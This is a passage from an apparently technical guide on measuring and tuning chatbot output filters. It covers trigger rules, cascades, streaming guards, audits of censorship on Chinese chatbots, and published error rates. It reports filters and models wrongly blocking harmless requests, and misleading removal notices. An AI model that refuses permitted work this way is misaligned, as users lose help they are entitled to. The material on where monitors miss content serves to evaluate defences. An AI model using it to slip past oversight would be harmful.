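The simplest rule removes a response if any trigger fires. Suppose a filter has five triggers, and each one fires on 1% of acceptable responses. If their mistakes are independent, the filter keeps 95.1% of acceptable responses (0.99⁵) and wrongly removes the other 4.9%. Of the 9,900 acceptable responses in the earlier example, it would remove about 485, compared with 99 for a single trigger.

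An agreement rule removes a response only if several triggers fire. The table assumes that each trigger also catches 60% of prohibited responses and that all five are independent.

| Triggers that must fire | Acceptable responses removed | Prohibited responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4.9% | 99% |
| At least two | 0.1% | 91% |
| At least three | 0.001% | 68% |
| All five | Almost none | 8% |

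Requiring two triggers instead of one helps less than it seems to, because triggers are rarely independent and the same texts tend to set off several of them. The earlier sentence about soldiers killing everyone in a village contains a word on many keyword lists, has a very negative sentiment score and fits OpenAI's definition of violence.

Suppose all the false alarms come from the 2% of acceptable responses that cover such subjects, and each trigger fires on a random half of these, so its false positive rate is still 1%. The any-trigger rule now removes 1.9% of acceptable responses instead of 4.9%, but the two-trigger rule removes 1.6% instead of 0.1%. Correlation therefore reduces false positives under the any-trigger rule but eliminates most of the benefit of requiring two triggers to fire. If all five triggers always fired together, every rule would remove 1% of acceptable responses,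 and four of the triggers would be redundant.

An operator can check whether triggers make the same mistakes by running all of them on the same acceptable responses. Two independent triggers with 1% false positive rates would both fire on about one response in 10,000. If both fire on 50 in 10,000, their mistakes overlap heavily.

Triggers that use different evidence are more likely to complement each other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier that reads the text with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it writes. Together, the two could detect harmful exchanges better than either alone.

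Requiring several triggers to fire before blocking a response makes sense only if they test for the same thing. A response that leaks the codename "Project Heron" is unlikely to be toxic, so a filter that also required a high toxicity score would let almost every leak through. An exact match with a secret name should be enough to block a response, while a hate speech filter could reasonably require both a high toxicity score and a flag from a guard model.

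A third design, the cascade, runs a fast check on every response and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, better check. Suppose the fast check is the invented filter from the previous section at a threshold of 0.3, where it flags 96 of 100 prohibited responses and 990 of 9,900 acceptable ones. The slower check might then also flag 90 of the 96 and 50 of the 990. The cascade would wrongly remove those 50 acceptable responses, while the fast check alone would wrongly remove 198 to reach the same recall. The slower check runs on only 11% of the responses, but it can't catch the four prohibited ones that the fast check missed, so the fast check needs a low threshold.

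Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built such a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about 43% as much as running the better classifier on all traffic. A later version, with a probe as the cheap check, flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial on Anthropic's live service, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system without a cascade. Both figures are shares of all traffic rather than false positive rates, and a filter for a broader subject such as hate speech might flag far more.

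In another version of the cascade, the first check also removes clearly harmful texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe has two thresholds, and a language model that needs more compute decides only the cases that score between them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a wider band misses fewer harmful texts but sends more texts to the second stage. On four of five datasets, widening the margin on either side of the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by only a few thousandths. The exception was toxicity, where the threshold was 0.15, so the wider margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30 and sent most texts to the second stage.

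### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human reviewers can also decide whether to remove responses with scores in the middle range. In the invented example, the filter could show responses that score below 0.5, remove those above 0.9 and send the rest to reviewers. The reviewers would get 224 of every 10,000 responses, 35 of them prohibited. If they judged every one correctly, the system would catch 90 prohibited responses and wrongly remove 9 acceptable ones, while a single threshold of 0.5 would wrongly remove 198.

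Having people review responses before users see them rarely suits live chat. A service with a million responses a day would need 22,400 reviews, or about 373 hours of work at a minute each. Every user whose response fell in the band would wait at least a minute for an answer, and longer at busy times. Reviewers would have to read private conversations, which privacy rules may forbid. They would also make mistakes, especially on borderline cases.

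Human review works for text that can wait, such as a draft email or a product description that a shop will publish the next day. In live chat, a slower model can replace the reviewer. The service can also show the response and queue it for later review, which won't protect that user but does produce labels for setting the thresholds.

### When to check a response that streams

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a guard built for finished text leaves a streaming service with two poor options. The service can hold the response back until the check is complete, or it can display words as they arrive and retract them later if the guard blocks the response. Checking and releasing the text in small chunks is a compromise.

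The table compares the three for a 160-token response from a model that writes 40 tokens a second, assuming 10-token chunks and 36 milliseconds per check.

| Method | Wait for the first words | Text the check can use | Prohibited text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | About 4 seconds | All of it | Only what the check misses |
| Release checked chunks | About 0.3 seconds | Only the text so far | Chunks that passed before the harm was clear |
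| Show and retract | Almost none | All of it, if the check waits for the end | Everything displayed before the retraction |

Holding the response works well for short answers, but a 1,000-token answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen for 25 seconds. Showing the text and retracting it later lets the filter use the full context, but the user may have read the whole text by then.

The response length and checking time in the table come from *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard that checks one sentence or part of a sentence at a time. A buffer holds each chunk until the guard approves it, while the model writes the next one. In the paper's simulation, a single check at the end added 36 milliseconds to the total response time. Pausing the model for each of 16 checks added 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds,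 as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second.

Streaming a response in chunks can still expose harmful text. If only the fourth step of a set of instructions makes their purpose clear, the user already has the first three. A keyword list can also miss "Project Heron" when "Project" ends one chunk and "Heron" starts the next. To catch it, the filter has to search across the boundary and hold back any text at the end of a chunk that could be the start of a listed entry.

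Repeated checks can also take a lot of compute. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, simulated a guard that rereads the whole response every 32 tokens. The guard reads 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token response, which is 5.5 times the response's length. For a 1,280-token response, it reads 20.5 times the length. Their streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, avoids this by processing each new token once.

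### Many checks on one response

False alarms add up when a filter checks a response repeatedly, such as after each sentence. Twenty independent checks, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, would wrongly stop about 2% of acceptable responses. In practice, consecutive checks cover much of the same text, so a response that passes the tenth check will probably pass the eleventh, and the total should be lower.

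However, each check may have a much higher error rate than a test on finished responses suggests, because an unfinished response can look worse than the complete one. For example, the earlier answer quotes "You are worthless and everyone hates you" and then explains how to report a bully. When only its first sentence has streamed, the text contains only the abuse.

Yu and colleagues measured this on StreamSafe, their own set of responses, which also includes the reasoning some models write before they answer. The table shows how well each guard classified complete responses and how many safe responses it flagged at some point when checking them piece by piece.

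| Guard | F1 on complete responses | Safe responses flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B, for complete text) | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard | 95.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8% | 59.4% |
| SentGuard | 98.7% | About 4.8% |

The last figure follows from SentGuard's average of 7.41% over five datasets. SentGuard has an advantage on one of these, StreamSafe, because Yu and colleagues trained it on the same kind of data. On the other four, SentGuard flagged between 4.5% and 15.2% of safe responses. Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer safe responses on three of those four, but it was slower to catch the harmful ones.

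The other guards also raised false alarms much less often outside StreamSafe. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 7.9% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest. Even so, a high F1 on complete responses is a poor predictor of how a guard will behave on a stream.

The remedy is to set the threshold on whole streams. The operator runs the filter on acceptable responses exactly as it will run on the live service, records the highest score each response reaches, and chooses the cut-off from those scores. A 1% limit on false alarms then applies to whole responses, however many times each one is checked. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) likewise count a response as flagged if the filter fires at any time.

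Qwen3Guard-Stream also has an agreement rule, which flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so a single odd score does not interrupt an answer. The rule delays the alarm by only one token, but it can't prevent a false alarm when the model wrongly scores a whole sentence as unsafe.

### Filters built for partial text

Most labelled datasets mark a whole response as safe or unsafe, which doesn't teach a filter when to act. Yu and colleagues also trained their filter on responses cut off after different numbers of sentences. On WildGuardTest, this raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. The average over all five datasets was 90.5%.

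Zhao and colleagues looked for the token at which a response becomes unsafe. They had several models continue the text from each point. They then marked the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a language model also judged the text so far unsafe. Their streaming guard was about two points less accurate on average than the version for complete text.

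Kavumba and colleagues instead trained their filter, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. On 813 unsafe responses, it fired by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, fired later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe examples in XSTest that resemble unsafe ones. When they trained it on the worst continuation rather than the average, it fired by that point in 95.1% of cases but wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe examples. A forecasting filter may also stop a history lesson or a thriller that opens like a set of instructions.

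These timing results are probably too favorable, because the first sentence is already unsafe in 91% of the 813 responses. A filter that reacts to the user's question will therefore usually seem to fire on time. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a harder test, SingStreamBench. Some of its responses give safe background before turning harmful, some open similarly but stay safe, and some refuse a harmful request.

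Ant Group's researchers measured how often a system scored a random unsafe token higher than a random safe one. On an older dataset, their probe and the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream both did so about 95% of the time. On SingStreamBench, the probe did so 96% of the time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 89%. The researchers created SingStreamBench themselves, but the result suggests that older datasets don't reveal differences in timing.

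In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three streaming filters on the same 813 responses. To compare them at equal false alarm rates, they set each filter's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe responses. Their own filter, ToRA, reuses the first half of the chatbot's calculations and runs an adjusted version of the second half.

| Filter | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 1% limit | Median delay at 5% and 1% | Extra time per token |
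|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 and 17 tokens | 86% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 and 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 and 8 tokens | 3.5% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% lowered every filter's recall by more than 20 points. It also made the filters slower to react, because they needed more evidence before firing. The extra time from running a separate guard applies to a small chatbot on a single graphics card, where a guard of the same size nearly doubles the work. A guard beside a much larger chatbot would add proportionally less.

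False alarms are far rarer on everyday text. In Ant Group's own test on maths, coding and general questions, SingProbe flagged 0.01% to 0.04% of the responses. A live service's false alarm rate depends on how many of its conversations resemble those questions and how many resemble the prompts in XSTest.

### Retracted answers on five Chinese chatbots

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied text removal on live services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), a paper for the security conference NDSS. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 politically sensitive questions and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. From 9 to 16 March 2025, they asked each chatbot all 240 versions five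 times, always in a new chat.

A program typed the questions into each website and recorded what appeared on the page. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server, so they could compare the text that reached the computer with the text on the screen.

They found blocks at three stages: on the question, around the web search and on the response. Blocks on the question were almost fully consistent. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen each blocked the same questions in all five runs, and Baidu-Chat blocked a question at this stage only once. Blocks on the response were much less consistent. Of the 349 queries whose responses were blocked at least once (counting the same question separately for each service), only 29, or 8%, led to a block in all five runs.

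A fixed filter can block some answers to a question and allow others. The question is identical in every run, but the response varies because a model chooses its words partly at random, so a rule against a particular name removes only the responses that mention it. DeepSeek blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?" unusually consistently, probably because almost any answer names Xi Jinping.

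Suppose the filter has a 60% chance of blocking each response to a question. The chance of at least one block in five runs is then about 99%, but the chance of five blocks is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That is close to the observed share, although the true chance surely varies between questions. An auditor who asked such a question only once would miss the block 40% of the time, so audits of response filters should repeat each question and report the share of runs blocked.

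The study can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers inferred the blocks from traffic and had no access to the filters' rules. A filter whose decisions varied could produce the same pattern. The researchers also can't tell whether a service used a keyword list, like the one China's standard describes, or a classifier. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which sent explicit error codes. For Baidu-Chat and Doubao, the researchers relied on signs such as pop-up messages and answers that broke off.

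All five services had already sent some or all of the removed response to the user's device. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sometimes displayed an answer briefly before replacing it with a notice. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text sent before the block was on average nearly as long as a complete answer, so a fast reader could have seen much of it. Baidu-Chat sent complete responses but displayed only part of them, sometimes just a word or two.

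In an example from the conference slides, Ablove and colleagues asked about mass surveillance in China. The browser received links to Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, several sentences about surveillance across the country, and then an error code. The page showed only a warning. The researchers caution in the slides that such leaks may not last, and the companies have since changed their services. The researchers deliberately chose sensitive questions, so the results don't measure the false positive rate in ordinary use.

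### The notices users get

The five services explained removals in different ways, and some of the notices could mislead users about what had happened.

| Type of notice | Example | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Qwen: "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" | The connection failed |
| Change of subject | DeepSeek: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." | The chatbot doesn't cover this topic |
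| Warning | Qwen: "output text data may contain inappropriate content!" | A filter objected to the answer |
| Apparent refusal | Doubao: "Sorry, I can't answer your question" (in Chinese) | The model declined |

Qwen put its error and its warning in the same notice, so a user could reasonably blame the connection and try again. Because Qwen blocked responses inconsistently, the second attempt might work. Qwen also sometimes showed a warning but left the answer on the screen, so the user could read it and judge the warning.

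Doubao's notice is the hardest to recognize as a removal because its text appears as a normal response, although a pop-up suggests changing the subject. The models also wrote real refusals. DeepSeek did so in 36 cases, beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and the researchers had to check the traffic to distinguish these from blocks.

A more honest notice would say that an automatic filter removed the answer, possibly by mistake, and could include a button to report an error. If the user has already seen part of the answer, the notice should also say that the text is incomplete, because someone who has read three steps of first-aid advice needs to know that a fourth is missing.

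## Finding errors after launch

A filter's log of removed responses makes precision easy to measure. If a filter removed 30,000 responses last month and reviewers find that 300 of a random 1,000 broke the rule, precision is about 30% and roughly 9,000 of the removals were correct. But the log doesn't include the rule-breaking responses that the filter missed, because those went to users.

Judging a filter only by the responses it removes can lead to the wrong change. In the invented example from the section on thresholds, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 raises precision from 31% to 86%. It also raises misses from 10 to 45, which nobody will notice unless someone reads the responses that passed.

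### Estimating the misses

Suppose the same filter passed 1,000,000 responses, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and found 2 that broke the rule. That rate, 0.1%, suggests about 1,000 misses in total. The Wilson interval, used earlier for test sets, runs from about 0.027% to 0.36%, so the true number could plausibly be between 270 and 3,600. If the filter correctly removed 9,000 other responses, its false negative rate would be 10%, but could be as low as 3% or as high as 29%.

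Reading more responses narrows the range slowly. If reviewers read 8,000 and found 8, the range would still be 510 to 1,970.

A cheaper method is to read more of the responses that scored just below the threshold, where misses are usually most common. Suppose 50,000 of the passed responses scored close to the threshold and the other 950,000 scored much lower. Reviewers again read 2,000, but take half from each group:

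| Score | Responses | Read | Prohibited | Responses each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 50 | 900 |
| Much lower | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. Without them, 18 in 2,000 would suggest 9,000 misses, ten times too many.

The range for the responses near the threshold is now about 570 to 1,410. If there really are 1,000 misses and 900 of them are near the threshold, this method will typically be off by about 370 misses, compared with about 710 for a simple random sample of the same size.

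The low-scoring responses remain the weak point, because finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 still leaves room for up to about 2,850 among the 950,000. These would be the cases the classifier handles worst, such as polite insults or unfamiliar slang. An operator can look for them by running a different guard model on the low-scoring responses and reading a larger share of those it flags, again weighting the results.

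Reviewers' mistakes also matter when misses are this rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 1,000 acceptable responses as prohibited, a sample of 2,000 will produce about two false misses, as many as the real ones in the first estimate. A second person should therefore check every response marked as prohibited.

### Silent trials and useful logs

In a silent trial, a new rule runs on live responses, but the service only records which ones it would have blocked. Bedrock's report-only setting allows this. Suppose a team adds "heron" to its keyword list to keep Project Heron confidential. In a one-day trial, the entry matches 40 responses, and 39 of them are about birds. The team can then change the entry to "Project Heron" before turning on blocking.

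The trial should also measure what the new rule adds to the existing filter. If the rule fires on 500 responses and the filter already removes 480 of them, reviewers should read the other 20 to judge the rule's value. On a service that streams responses, the trial has to check partial text at the same points as the live filter would, because unfinished responses cause extra false alarms.

During a silent trial, users still see any prohibited responses that the rule would have blocked. An operator might therefore limit the trial to a few hours if the rule targets instructions on self-harm, but run it for several weeks if it targets mild swearing.

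Once the rule is live, each log entry should record:

- every trigger that fired, with its score and threshold
- the versions of the keyword list, the guard model and the chatbot
- the language of the response
- how much of the text the user had already seen

Recording only one trigger for a blocked answer can mislead the person who fixes the error. If a poorly chosen keyword and a high toxicity score both blocked an answer about first aid, deleting the keyword would not restore the answer.

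### What appeals can and cannot show

A log is a more reliable way to find out why an answer disappeared than asking the chatbot. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatGPT user who asked why one of four pencil sketches of foxes had disappeared. The chatbot replied that it didn't know. Other users got explanations that made no sense.

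Gao and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, studied how companies explain moderation and how users experience it. They read the policies of 14 generative AI tools from US companies, then searched Reddit by keyword for posts about moderation. The search found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 were relevant. They analysed a random 130 of these, with 3,839 comments, covering six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and Copilot's image generator. All the posts dated from October 2024 or earlier.

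For all six tools, users gave examples of filters blocking plainly malicious requests, and for three of them users praised this. They also complained:

| Complaint | Tools (of 6) |
|---|---|
| The filter ignored context, such as fiction or art | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| The explanation was unclear | 5 |
| The published rules were unclear | 3 |
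| Appeals worked badly | 3 |

One user couldn't use the word "headshot" to ask for a portrait. Another could have the superheroes Nightwing and Starfire get married, but not Batman and Catwoman.

The study can't show how common these errors are. The table counts tools rather than users, and the researchers searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", which people mostly use when something has gone wrong. They also looked only at creative tasks. Many of the complaints are about images or blocked prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about the removal of written responses.

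Few complaints reach the operator in a useful form because few policies explain how to contest a block. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or removed responses. Only three invited feedback from users who thought a block was wrong. DreamStudio, an image generator, suggested trying again with a different prompt.

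Even a good appeals process would miss most wrongful removals, because many users never complain. One Midjourney user had many harmless requests blocked but didn't contact support, because it "takes time and effort every time". A user of ChatGPT's image generator got so many warnings that they stopped using it. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), founder Joseph Perla said his business users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often.

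In the example at the start of this section, about 21,000 of the 30,000 removals were wrong. If 1% of affected users appeal, the operator will receive 210 appeals, which won't identify the other 20,790 errors. A fall in appeals could mean that the filter has improved or that users have given up. Appeals are even less useful for finding misses, because someone who asked for abuse and got it has no reason to complain.

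Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating how often the filter is wrong. Thirty complaints about "headshot" would lead the operator to a bad entry in the keyword list. To estimate the error rate, reviewers still need a random sample of blocked responses, including ones nobody appealed.

The researchers also suggest showing a warning instead of blocking where possible, and publishing the list of banned terms, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science. A published list would make the filter easier to avoid, so a reasonable compromise for most entries, though not for a secret codename, would be to tell users which term caused a removal.

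### Testing each language and group

An overall error rate can hide problems in one language, just as it can for one topic, and a random sample may not reveal them. If 2% of a service's responses are in Tamil, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 40 of them. If the operator found no errors in those 40, it could rule out only Tamil error rates above about 7%. The operator has to draw a separate sample for each language.

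User groups are harder to sample because a service often doesn't know who its users are and may have no good reason to ask. It can still test responses that mention different groups or use different dialects, as described earlier. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that much more attention has gone to preventing undesired text than to ensuring people can generate appropriate text. They ask whose stories won't get told as generative AI is used more widely, from schools to Hollywood.

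#### Adapting a guard model to Taiwan

Testing by language may not be enough, because people in different places use the same language differently. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, April 2026) gives the example of 媳婦, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. The paper describes how researchers at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese phone company, adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage.

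They started with about 25,000 conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and about 75,000 posts from a popular Taiwanese discussion board. They kept only the questions and used scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to choose 2,939 to label. At least two annotators labelled each question and discussed any disagreements. This produced 669 unsafe examples.

To get additional harmful questions, Chu and colleagues used a model with its safety training removed to turn harmless questions into harmful ones. People checked the results and kept 633. The final set also contained 16,832 harmless questions, so about 7% of it was unsafe, a share they consider close to real use. They trained the guard on 16,267 of these examples and tested it on 665 others.

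The table gives results for the original guard, TWGuard, and two versions trained on smaller sets in which about half the examples were unsafe. The counts for the three adapted versions were calculated from the published rates.

| Guard | Training examples | Harmless prompts flagged (of 532) | Harmful prompts missed (of 133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | None from Taiwan | 14 (2.6%) | 58 (43.6%) |
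| TWGuard | 16,267 | 1 (0.2%) | 8 (6.0%) |
| Balanced, with generated examples | 2,336 | 5 (0.9%) | 5 (3.8%) |
| Balanced, without them | 1,078 | 9 (1.7%) | 3 (2.3%) |

Adapting the guard therefore reduced both kinds of error. About 69% of the original guard's misses were gossip questions in a local style, which sound like requests for information but often carry an insult. One asked how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. Other misses contained Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters.

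Another guard, Qwen3Guard, made the opposite error in strict mode. It flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine.

The result from the smallest training set, 1,078 local examples, may be the most useful to other operators because a small company could label that many. After training on that set, the guard missed only 3 harmful prompts and still flagged fewer harmless ones than the original guard.

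TWGuard's false positive rate of 0.2% is based on a single error, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. The reported rate is probably also too low because Chu and colleagues drew the harmless examples from questions with low toxicity scores, which should include few that merely resemble harmful ones. The test covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well TWGuard would judge a chatbot's responses.

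Chu and colleagues report the false positive rate because, in their experience with deployed guards, false positives "substantially degrade user experience" and raise maintenance costs. They give no error rate from deployment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to live traffic.

### Retesting after a change

An operator should measure the error rates again after changing the keyword list, the guard model, its instructions or a threshold. A change of chatbot calls for a different test from a change of filter:

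- To detect a change in the filter, run it on a fixed set of saved responses and compare the decisions with the previous ones.
- To detect the effect of a new chatbot, have it answer a fixed set of prompts and run the filter on the new responses. Saved responses can't reveal that the new model swears more or quotes more slurs.

Running both tests on a schedule also catches changes that a supplier makes without notice. In 2025, Techzine reported, citing a post on a developer forum, that Google had replaced a version of its Gemini model in this way. An app called InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, became unusable because users were now told that their experiences were too explicit to process. Another developer said the change left people stuck partway through telling their story in intake interviews. The reports don't settle whether a filter or the model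 itself was responsible, but testing a few dozen typical accounts of such experiences every night would have revealed the problem either way.

The retest has to detect new kinds of failure. Dai and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give answers that seem to comply but don't deliver what the user asked for. A script that looks for "I can't" would count these as successes, and an operator might then blame the filter for complaints that the model caused. The test should also use the interface customers use, since a model's answers on a chat website can differ from its answers to developers.

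Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 changed several times within months. They cause a "fallback", in which a less capable model takes over the request. Fallbacks aren't response removals in the strict sense, but their error rates go out of date in the same way:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with deliberately cautious safeguards |
| July | It returns with a new classifier that may cause more false positives |
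| August | Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |

At launch, Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The July classifier instead made them more common, Montti reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (2026).

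The August improvement came from changes to both the rule and the classifier's behaviour. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the launch version blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic then spent several weeks revising the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. Comparing error rates from before and after such a revision requires labelling the test set again, because some removals that used to be correct may now count as mistakes.

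### Error rates that companies publish

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published figures on their filters, but the figures measure different things:

| Filter | Published figure | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.38% refusal rate, or a rise of 0.38 points | 5,000 conversations |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 0.05% of traffic refused | Live traffic |
| Fable 5's biology safeguards | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Anthropic's own testing across its products |
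| Microsoft's response-only filter | 0.11% of turns blocked, 81% of them after harmless prompts | 150,454 real inputs, replayed and labelled automatically |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Average precision of 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment | Labelled test data |

Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.38% the refusal rate on production traffic and say it limited the system's use, but NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* describes it as an increase in Claude's refusals of harmless queries. An increase excludes refusals Claude would have made anyway, while a total refusal rate could include them. In 5,000 conversations, a 0.38-point increase is only 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant.

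The newer figure of 0.05% sets an upper limit on wrongful refusals. Nearly all traffic is acceptable, so even if every refusal was a mistake, the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. A million exchanges a day would produce at most about 500 wrongful refusals.

The refusal rate does not measure misses. To find them, Cunningham and colleagues rely on people who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as a model without the filter would give. This is good evidence that the filter is hard to break, but it does not measure the false negative rate in ordinary use.

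The 85% drop in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is relative, so it could mean a drop from 10% of biology queries to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the looser rules let through.

Microsoft's figures are the only ones in the table that include an estimate of misses on real inputs, because the automatic grader also checked the responses that passed. A customer can't work out the error rates at any particular threshold from OpenAI's average precision figures.

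None of these figures is broken down by language or user group, and none combines human-checked removals with human-checked samples of the responses that passed. A customer comparing suppliers should therefore ask for four counts from recent live traffic, broken down by language: how many removals people reviewed, how many of those removals were wrong, how many allowed responses people reviewed, and how many of those responses broke the rule.
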